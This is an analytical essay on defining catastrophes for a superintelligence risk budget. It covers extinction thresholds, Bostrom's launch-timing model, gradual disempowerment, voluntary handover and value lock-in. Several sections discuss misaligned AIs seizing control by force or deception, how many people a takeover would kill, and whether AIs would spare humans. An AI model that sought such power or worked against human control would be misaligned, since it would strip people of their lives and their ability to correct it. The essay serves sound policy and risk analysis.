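The tournament's definition counts a disaster as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survive, so it would include one that left 4,000 people alive in bunkers. This is sensible for a risk budget. If the rule required everyone to die, a project could pass the test even if only one submarine crew survived. The drawback is that the definition counts the disaster as extinction even if the survivors eventually rebuild civilization.

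A disaster that killed 95% of humanity is more troubling, because it would leave 400 million survivors and so wouldn't count as extinction. The budget would include only the risk that the survivors later died out. Forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, according to a related question listed on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022). If an assessor used that figure, a 4% risk of such a disaster would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the total. The project could pass a 1% limit despite a 4% chance of killing more than seven billion people.

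Extinction can also come long after the event that causes it. Metaculus forecasters estimated when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe caused extinction before 2300. Their median answer was 2046, with a central range from 2033 to 2086. In an extreme case, an engineered virus could make everyone infertile without otherwise harming their health. Humanity would then die out over about a century, with no early deaths. A budget that covered only deaths within ten years of launch would miss this outcome. Drafters can avoid the problem by counting an event against the budget if it occurs within the period and makes extinction practically unavoidable, no matter when the last person dies.

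The hardest case is one where conscious AIs with good lives replace humans, which Greaves's improved definition would not count as extinction. Greaves's reason to care about intelligence in particular is that only humans have developed technology that greatly increases population and living standards, and only humans have a realistic prospect of settling space, so our extinction would probably lose far more value than another species' would. But superintelligent machines would have the same abilities, so someone who holds the total view might think that replacing humans with them would lose little value or even add some.

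This reasoning is a poor basis for a treaty. Without an accepted test for consciousness, a developer could excuse the deaths of eight billion people with a claim that nobody could check. Even if the claim were true, on the person-affecting view the successors' happiness would not compensate the people who died. Both are further reasons to count the killing of all humans regardless of what replaces them.

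Voluntary replacement is a different case, in which people might gradually transfer their minds to computers or choose to have no more children. Forecasting questions differ on whether machine successors count as part of humanity. Some exclude them by requiring descent through live births, while *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, a prediction-market question about AI risk, includes any non-biological successors that humans "voluntarily turned into". Any exception for voluntary change needs safeguards, because a superintelligence could be persuasive enough to make people's consent meaningless. One option is to require that biological humans remain free to continue as they are.

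The table compares the tournament's definition with the two moral views that do most to explain why extinction is bad.

| Case | Fewer than 5,000 people left? | Person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 survivors rebuild civilization | Yes | Almost as bad as extinction | Much less bad |
| 95% of people die and civilization never recovers | No | Almost as bad as extinction | Almost as bad as extinction |
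| Everyone becomes infertile | Yes, after about a century | Much less bad, unless people's wish for descendants counts | As bad as extinction |
| Conscious machines with good lives kill and replace everyone | Yes | As bad as extinction | Perhaps not bad overall |

In every row, the definition conflicts with at least one of the views or matches it only after a long time. The definition is still useful because such cases are probably much rarer than ordinary extinction or survival. The exception is the second row, since many experts think a disaster with survivors is more likely than extinction.

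### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Counting only extinction doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how high a risk of extinction would be worth taking for people alive today. He deliberately adopts the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and, without superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die.

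The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

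If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, people would have a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, or 140 years on average, which is much more than 40.

The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

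x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With constant death rates, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk of death, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400 in the main example. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence did not affect aging and added only 20 years to life expectancy, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
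|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. In a later version of the model, Bostrom discounts future years at 3% annually. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the maximum risk to 44%.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When a reader took the 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this reading could be "highly misleading", because the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises. The mistake is understandable, since the table that gives these percentages is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

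The percentages apply only to extinction. In his conclusion, Bostrom says that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because such a system would not necessarily kill everyone. Whether a takeover that leaves survivors should count is a separate question.

### Why the total view gives a lower threshold

Developers could delay launch while researchers make the technology safer, so a choice between now and never is unrealistic. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk of extinction at launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. But some of the people who could have benefited die during the delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people alive today is only about eight months.

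His formula for the best launch date implies a threshold. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, people alive today do best if developers launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Faster progress makes it stricter, because each year of waiting then improves safety more.

On the total view, ordinary deaths during a delay barely reduce the value of humanity's whole future, because new people are born to replace those who die. Delay is bad mainly because something else, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, might make humanity extinct before superintelligence could protect it. Binder weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch itself in a 2021 model of deployment risk, which Bostrom cites among earlier work. The aim is simply to maximize the probability that humanity survives both.

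In Binder's model, it is worth waiting as long as a year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the year's background risk reduces humanity's chance of surviving until then. If h is the yearly background risk of extinction, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

h / (h + r)

This formula is almost the same as the previous one, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of each person's yearly risk of death, which is far larger. Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death is 2.5%. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 works out at about 0.013% a year, and even that includes the danger from AI.

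| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Threshold for people alive today | Threshold on the total view, background risk 0.1% a year | Threshold on the total view, background risk 0.013% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.14% | 0.02% |

In the middle row, the total view gives a threshold between 20 and 150 times lower, even though extinction is still the only outcome counted. Some people with this outlook have reached similar numbers by intuition. In a discussion called *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, a commenter with "vaguely total utilitarian preferences" said they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. That would add up to a total risk of about 1% over a hundred models.

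The low thresholds depend on being able to launch later. If the choice were now or never, any constant background risk would eventually cause human extinction, so launching would be better under Binder's model at almost any risk. The total view therefore supports a temporary ban, lifted once the technology is safe enough, much more strongly than a permanent one.

A strict threshold would be bad for people alive today. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. It would take about 28 years to reach 1%, and in Bostrom's model half of the people now alive would die before then. The average life expectancy of everyone now alive would be about 700 years, compared with 1,120 if developers waited only eight months. Supporters of a 1% limit should be willing to defend this loss, or explain why they doubt that superintelligence would extend lives so much.

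### Objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to consider only people alive today. He objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would reject the whole idea rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also suspects that the paper's stated limits will let Bostrom disown the policies that readers draw from it.

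Bostrom answered similar objections from Jan Kulveit in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He agreed that people might quote the paper misleadingly. On consent, he replied that a patient can make the final decision about surgery even if someone else analyzes the odds. This is a reasonable defense of doing the analysis, but it leaves open who would decide for humanity. The Statement on Superintelligence addresses this by requiring strong public support as well as safety.

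People's concern for others could also change the result. Bostrom argues that these concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents who would delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who would hurry it for their grandparents. But this covers only people who already exist. Oliver Habryka argued that the model leaves out something nearly everyone values. His example was universal infertility, which he is confident almost any politician would call a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they served current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to all possible future people. Habryka accepted that, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all whether humanity ends.

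Another commenter doubted that the concern is strong. He cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked in the simplest way did not find extinction uniquely bad. But even a weak concern makes the best delay much longer. A commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. In every scenario he tried, the best delay was at least four years. The case for an early launch at high risk therefore depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

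Readers also questioned the benefits. Bostrom said he had chosen 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even at high risk. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would favor a later launch. One commenter doubted that everyone would receive the new treatments. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them, the average gain would be about four and a half hours of life, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000.

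One objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter compared a deal with a 97% chance that everyone dies to one in which 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The two deals are equally good under the simple model, but the commenter thought that most people would find the second abhorrent, and that the first is even worse because it probably leaves nobody to continue humanity. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

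The example shows that extinction has no special importance under person-affecting reasoning. That reasoning supports a budget that counts expected deaths, including those in disasters with survivors. A budget limited to extinction makes more sense on the total view, which also gives the lower thresholds.

### A tyranny that keeps everyone alive

Neither view justifies leaving out every outcome in which people survive. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, the commenter cousin_it described a future in which powerful people align AI to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. He thinks such futures are a typical result of nearly solving the alignment problem. Another commenter replied that the economic reason for servitude would disappear once machines did all work better than humans. Cousin_it answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, which machines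 would not change.

A budget that counts only extinction ignores the risk of permanent tyranny, even if such a future is unlikely. Suppose one project has a 2% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leaves people free and prosperous. A second has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, because its owners would monitor everyone on Earth and prevent any dangerous act, but it has a 60% chance of creating a permanent tyranny. A 1% limit on extinction risk would forbid the first project and permit the second. Longer lives through better medicine would not help the victims much, since they could spend 1,400 years under the same rulers.

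## Deciding whether permanent disempowerment counts

Some people who fear superintelligence worry more about losing control of it than about dying. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes the danger as a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and says the AI industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Before setting an acceptable level, the drafter of a risk budget has to decide whether losing control counts if people survive it.

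*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as an outcome in which survivors lose influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Laws and elections might continue even then, because people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. The paper treats the loss of human agency as a broad event that overlaps with extinction, and disempowerment as the part of it in which people survive. A risk budget needs the same separation so that it doesn't count a takeover that kills everyone under both extinction and loss of agency.

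The paper also represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but doesn't specify how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest. A democracy could therefore have the same number as a dictatorship whose ruler commands the AI systems. Rule by a small human group is a separate candidate for the budget, so this section considers outcomes in which no human is in charge.

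### Takeover with survivors

AI systems might seize control by force or deception and leave some or all people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with humans that they largely honor. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

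| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want people dead, or want to alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |

Most of Greenblatt's reasoning concerns industrial expansion. If the AIs cared nothing about humans and had no outside reason to spare them, their factories and power plants would eventually make Earth uninhabitable. But sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could ever reach. Even a very slight motive might therefore be enough for them to spare people. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a motive, either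 from their training or because other civilizations would reward them for sparing humans. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or were racing each other. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and protects people from the expansion.

One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that such caring would come from training at only about 1%. Developers would have to solve much of alignment to make an AI value actual humans, and if they had done that, there would probably be no takeover. A partial success might instead produce an AI that fills its computers with crude imitations of people praising its work.

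Another objection is that an AI with a slight motive to spare us wouldn't necessarily give up a slight share of resources to do so. About four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is still four galaxies. An AI would give those up for our sake only if it had little use for them after acquiring all the others. One forecaster expected 89% of people to die in a takeover. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%.

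Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about survival. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that if AI development continues on its present course, people may well end up comfortable but powerless. Farm animals suffer because humans want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would want nothing from us and so would have no reason to treat us badly. It would need only a little goodwill to keep us alive, just as most humans would save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources.

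His readers doubted that AIs would have exactly that much goodwill, since they would let us die if they valued humans slightly less and share power if they valued us slightly more. One reader pointed out that leaving Earth its sunlight might take as small a share of an AI's resources as a few dollars would take of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires don't give each of us a few dollars. Another replied that people do spend a small share of their wealth on endangered species, and that a similar share would be enough to save us. Neither comparison is strong evidence about minds that nobody has built yet, and the second has unpleasant implications because many endangered species survive only in reserves.

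"Survival" can also mean much less than it seems to. Greenblatt notes that an AI only slightly motivated to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. Nesov accepts that a superintelligence willing to devote few resources to humanity might kill everyone now alive and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The new population would not compensate the people who had died, just as replacement by conscious machines would not, so a budget should classify a takeover by what happens to the people alive when it begins.

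If Greenblatt is right, three-quarters of AI takeovers would leave survivors, so a risk budget limited to extinction would not count them. Yet he expects those takeovers to kill about 35% of people on average, which is nearly three billion deaths.

### Gradual loss of influence

People might also lose control without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit, one of the critics of Bostrom's launch model, and five co-authors explain how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people act deliberately to shape them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. Even dictators have needed workers and soldiers, so they have had to keep most of their subjects alive and fairly cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has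 had it.

Disempowerment could begin in the economy. Companies would replace workers with cheaper and better AI systems, and a company that refused would lose business to its rivals. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes the argument, people would then lose their part in economic decisions as well as their wages. With less income, they would also have less influence as customers.

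A government that lives on taxes from AI profits no longer needs productive citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments spend heavily on their citizens while allowing them little say, so the comparison better supports the claim that people can be comfortable but powerless. Norway complicates the comparison further, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

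In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of the news, art and companionship from which people form their values. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point of the process, because people rely on those values when they govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014. Kulveit and his co-authors care less about whether culture comes first than about how culture, the economy and the state affect each other. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and persuasion, which weaken the laws and customs that might have slowed automation. Eventually, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food.

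Humans could be permanently disempowered even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so a developer could pass every test of alignment without reducing this risk. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of important decisions, but concedes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, and their work expresses values that their human members would not have expressed alone, important work will drift away from human values while humans still do part of it.

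Critics reply that every AI will have an owner, so power will stay with people. Defenders answer that owners who check each decision will lose to those who let their systems act alone. This is plausible where competition is fierce, as in finance or war, but less so for courts and schools, which don't go out of business for being slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* also criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for generally assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A recession or a political backlash could interrupt it. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data center in their community. Voters can still act on that opposition, but according to the theory of Kulveit and his co-authors, they would need to do so before their governments stopped depending on them.

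A drafter also has to ask how much of this danger superintelligence would add. AI at roughly human level might be enough to replace most workers. If so, much of the risk would remain in the baseline even if superintelligence were banned. Superintelligence could still add to the risk by speeding up disempowerment or making it impossible to reverse.

### Three outcomes behind the word "doom"

In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Nesov separates three outcomes. The best is "eutopia", a very good future in which people who want to can grow into much more capable beings, with no fixed limit on how much they matter in the long run. The worst is extinction. Disempowerment lies between them, and people sometimes group it with eutopia and sometimes with extinction. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of all three outcomes can therefore report very different chances of "doom".

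Nesov says this confusion undermines both warnings about extinction and arguments for eutopia. People who expect AI to leave humans alive dismiss the warnings, although many of the same arguments would show that humans are likely to lose control. Others think disempowerment would be about as good as eutopia and much easier to get. Many of them already feel "both disempowered and OK", so a future without influence doesn't sound like a disaster to them. Nesov still thinks campaigners against extinction should keep their cause separate from disempowerment, since not everyone agrees that disempowerment is bad or avoidable.

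Nesov counts permanent disempowerment as a severe loss even if people are comfortable, partly because AIs would take nearly all of the four billion reachable galaxies. Under Bostrom's definition, leaving humanity only the Solar System could be an existential catastrophe. One reader replied to Nesov that it was absurd to put the loss of resources that nobody has or relies on in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. He argued that most people judge a future by comparing it with the present, so they are sorry to miss an improvement but frightened that life might become much worse. He also objected to the word "existential", because an existential war threatens to destroy a country, not just limit its growth.

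Nesov answered that humanity has a real prospect of claiming the galaxies, because it is the only known civilization in a position to do so, and that waiting even 1,000 years to build superintelligence safely would reduce that prospect very little. The critics replied that some other disaster might strike first, or that people might decide other galaxies were too expensive to reach. Another reader thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than humans would, so he worried much more about people being killed than about who got the galaxies.

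Permanent disempowerment means losing the power to make collective decisions as well as losing resources. The critics' argument concerns only the resources, and it is persuasive about the galaxies, at least for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today. Few people think about distant galaxies, and humans could lose them while still governing the Solar System. If AIs governed the Solar System too, people could no longer change the laws they lived under. Drafters can write the entry to cover control over human affairs and leave the galaxies to a separate entry if any party wants one.

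### Whether consent makes a difference

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever give up control voluntarily. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They also argue that if AI could prevent disasters better than any human, refusing to let it decide would lead to avoidable deaths.

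Mills listed several remarks by Dario Amodei that seem to fit this view. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems could distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

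Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

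His distinction is useful for a risk budget, but the boundary is hard to draw. Managing a power grid and allocating hospital beds in an epidemic are both tasks, but an AI that performed thousands of such tasks would be doing much of what governments do. The distinction should depend on whether people still set the goals and can take the tasks back. A city council that lets an AI run the traffic lights remains in charge if it can replace the AI next month. The economy in Amodei's essay is closer to government, because the AIs would decide what to reward.

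Consent to each step is also different from consent to the result. On the gradual route, companies choose to automate and customers choose the cheaper product, but nobody votes on the society that these choices produce. People may also go along with a change because they think they can't stop it, and a drafter shouldn't mistake that for consent. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

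Greenblatt makes exceptions for consent, so he doesn't count an informed human decision to die out as extinction, or AIs acquiring power through honest trade as takeover. The exception for trade suits a forecast about violence, but a risk budget that included it would leave out a major way humans could be permanently disempowered. Everyone could sell their land and shares to AIs at a fair price, and their children would then live in a world where humans owned nothing important.

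A referendum would be better evidence of consent, although a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to win one regardless of the merits. The result would also bind people who voted against the handover and everyone born later. Democracies accept these problems in ordinary elections because voters can change their minds at the next one. Voters couldn't reverse a permanent handover, so a majority vote seems a weak reason to leave the handover out of the risk budget.

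A handover that people can reverse shouldn't count, because it isn't permanent and counting it would forbid useful experiments, such as letting an AI manage a country's water supply for five years. But a legal right to end the arrangement isn't enough to make it reversible. People would also need the skills to do the work themselves, physical control over the equipment, and enough understanding to know when to intervene. Without that understanding, they might have an off switch but not know whether to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 20 years humans will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

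Drafters could require each handover to expire unless voters renew it, and require officials to practice taking control back. A reversible arrangement could still become permanent, and the budget should count that risk. If the chance of a handover is 30%, and one in ten handovers becomes irreversible, the risk to count is 3%.

### Altman and Brockman's statement

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the strongest public commitment so far to counting disempowerment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. They want every leading AI developer to make the same commitment. They also propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards.

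Their reason applies even if alignment succeeds. They write that a perfectly aligned AI that was "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They therefore seem to count loss of control as bad in itself, whether or not the AI treats people well. Their wording also seems to cover people giving up control voluntarily, since they make no exception for it.

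The statement ranks two outcomes but doesn't set a threshold. Someone could prefer no superintelligence to a certain loss of control and still accept a 1% or 10% chance of losing control in return for the benefits. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Amodei had complained five days earlier that unnamed rivals talked about "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they were building. A company could answer that complaint by publishing the largest risk of losing control that it would accept.

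### Four cases

Drafters will agree more easily on specific futures than on the word "disempowerment". In all four cases below, people survive but can never regain control of their collective decisions.

| Case | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but powerless | Counts, unless the AIs create a lot of well-being themselves | Counts if having a say is part of a good life, or if the comfort is unlikely to last | Doesn't count unless the AIs cause severe suffering elsewhere |
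| Confined | Counts, with the same exception | Counts, because people lose their homes and freedom | Counts if captivity causes severe distress |
| Impoverished | Counts, with the same exception | Counts, because most people become much worse off | Counts, and may be worse than extinction |
| Handed over by vote | Depends on what the AIs do, because the vote itself adds no well-being | Counts for those who voted no, less clearly for those who voted yes | Depends on how much suffering follows |

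Counting the cases where humans end up confined or poor should cause little argument. Greenblatt's shelter on a ruined Earth is an example of confinement, and the gradual route could end in poverty. Supporters of the total view might object that billions of happy AIs could make up for either outcome. But a government can't test whether AIs are happy, and few governments would accept that exchange on behalf of their citizens.

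The comfortable case divides people most. Elon Musk has said that after superintelligence humans will be "like pet Labradors", and many Labradors have pleasant lives. Someone who holds the person-affecting view and doesn't value self-government for its own sake might see no loss. They should still worry about how long the comfort would last. Bostrom's launch model assumes that people could live for another 1,400 years. A 0.1% chance each year that the AIs stopped caring for people would add up to a 75% chance over that time, and people would have no way to respond. Someone who expected human governments to fail more often than the AIs would not find this convincing.

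It still seems wise to count the comfortable case, because if a budget leaves it out and the AIs turn out to be worse rulers than expected, nobody can correct the mistake. If the budget includes it and the AIs would have been excellent rulers, people can hand over control later, though they miss some benefits in the meantime, including the lives that better medicine could have saved. Drafters who think that loss is large can give the case a small badness weight.

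The vote should make a difference only if people can reverse it. An irreversible vote doesn't excuse disempowerment on the total and suffering-focused views, because the vote doesn't change how well anyone's life goes. On the person-affecting view, it excuses disempowerment only for those who agreed to it, and a large minority would almost certainly vote against it.

### Dependence on ordinary institutions

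A definition of permanent disempowerment is too wide if it describes life today. Most people can't grow their own food, understand how banks work or influence a central bank's decisions. If the budget counted dependence on systems that people can't personally control, humanity would already count as disempowered.

The effect of this mistake depends on whether the budget limits total risk or added risk. If it limits total risk, the probability of the outcome would be 100% whether or not anyone built superintelligence, so no project could pass. If it limits added risk, superintelligence would add nothing to a condition that already exists, so even a complete AI takeover would not count against the budget.

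*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this by treating dependence as something that may or may not lead to disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* similarly separates disempowerment from deference when individuals use AI. A patient who follows a doctor's advice without understanding it defers to the doctor, but can still find another one. Societies likewise depend on central banks, but legislatures can change the laws that govern those banks.

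An entry that reflected this difference might read: "No person or institution can overrule AI systems on laws, the use of force or the distribution of resources, and the chance that anyone will regain that ability within a thousand years is below 5%." This would cover a parliament that still met but could no longer change anything. It would exclude a central bank, or an automatic safeguard against nuclear launches that people had chosen to make impossible to override. An assessor who follows Bostrom and one who follows Ord could disagree about how bad the earlier example of ten billion healthy people under AI rule would be, but both would have to count it.

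## Deciding whether value lock-in and extreme power concentration count

A budget entry for AI systems that nobody can overrule leaves out extreme power concentration, such as a dictator who commands the AI systems. It also leaves out value lock-in, such as a society that governs itself from day to day but has fixed its basic values forever, so that later generations can't correct a mistake in them. The two would often coincide, but a single entry for both will probably miss the cases where they don't.

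### Four combinations

Power is already unequal. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar fears a more extreme concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future.

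Even that world might change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill points out that a global dictator could later give up power or think carefully about what is right. He considers this unlikely, because most dictators want to keep their power and never have to hear opposing arguments.

| | Values can still change | Values can no longer change |
|---|---|---|
| Many people share power | Today's world of rival states and changing laws | Two democracies build AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither can ever leave |
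| A few people hold power | A junta takes over with military robots and collapses when its leaders quarrel | A dictator staffs the government and army with digital copies of himself |

The treaty in the table is MacAskill's example of lock-in without a dictator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that a single country could bind itself, for example by building AI that will retaliate against an attack even if retaliation also harms the country. Parents might cause lock-in without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill argues that if moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end it by passing on the morality of their own time.

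Ordinary use of AI might have a similar effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose values shape its AI systems and are shaped by them. In the model, the population can settle on a consensus that suits most or all of its groups badly. When developers give every system the same written values, distinct cultures keep converging even if people barely influence one another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that write today's values into the AI systems they rely on. Experts in long-term planning leave because each new crisis interrupts their work, and eventually the government lacks the people to revise those values. Both accounts are theoretical, but a drafter who considered only lock-in imposed by tyrants would miss these outcomes.

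The wording of the definition also affects what counts. Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. For example, if a dictator's subjects were AIs built to love the regime, they could overthrow it but never would. The three define lock-in by uncertainty instead, so a feature of the future locks in at a particular time if many outcomes had a real chance before then and far fewer do afterwards.

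This definition is too broad for a risk budget. Human extinction fits it, so a drafter who copied it would count extinction twice. Finnveden and his co-authors also admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent tyranny in a chapter of a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he argued that totalitarian regimes have ended in two ways. Foreign armies defeated some. In others, a new leader relaxed the system after the old one died or stepped down, as Khrushchev did after Stalin, partly because of news that people in freer countries lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries for comparison, and technology could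 give it better surveillance and much longer-lived leaders.

Caplan thinks such regimes could last indefinitely if each new ruler were as ruthless as the founder. In Econlib's book-club discussion *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a reader asked why twentieth-century successors so often lost their nerve, and mentioned the sight of Western prosperity as a possible reason. Longer lives alone might not help a regime much. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, apparently because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

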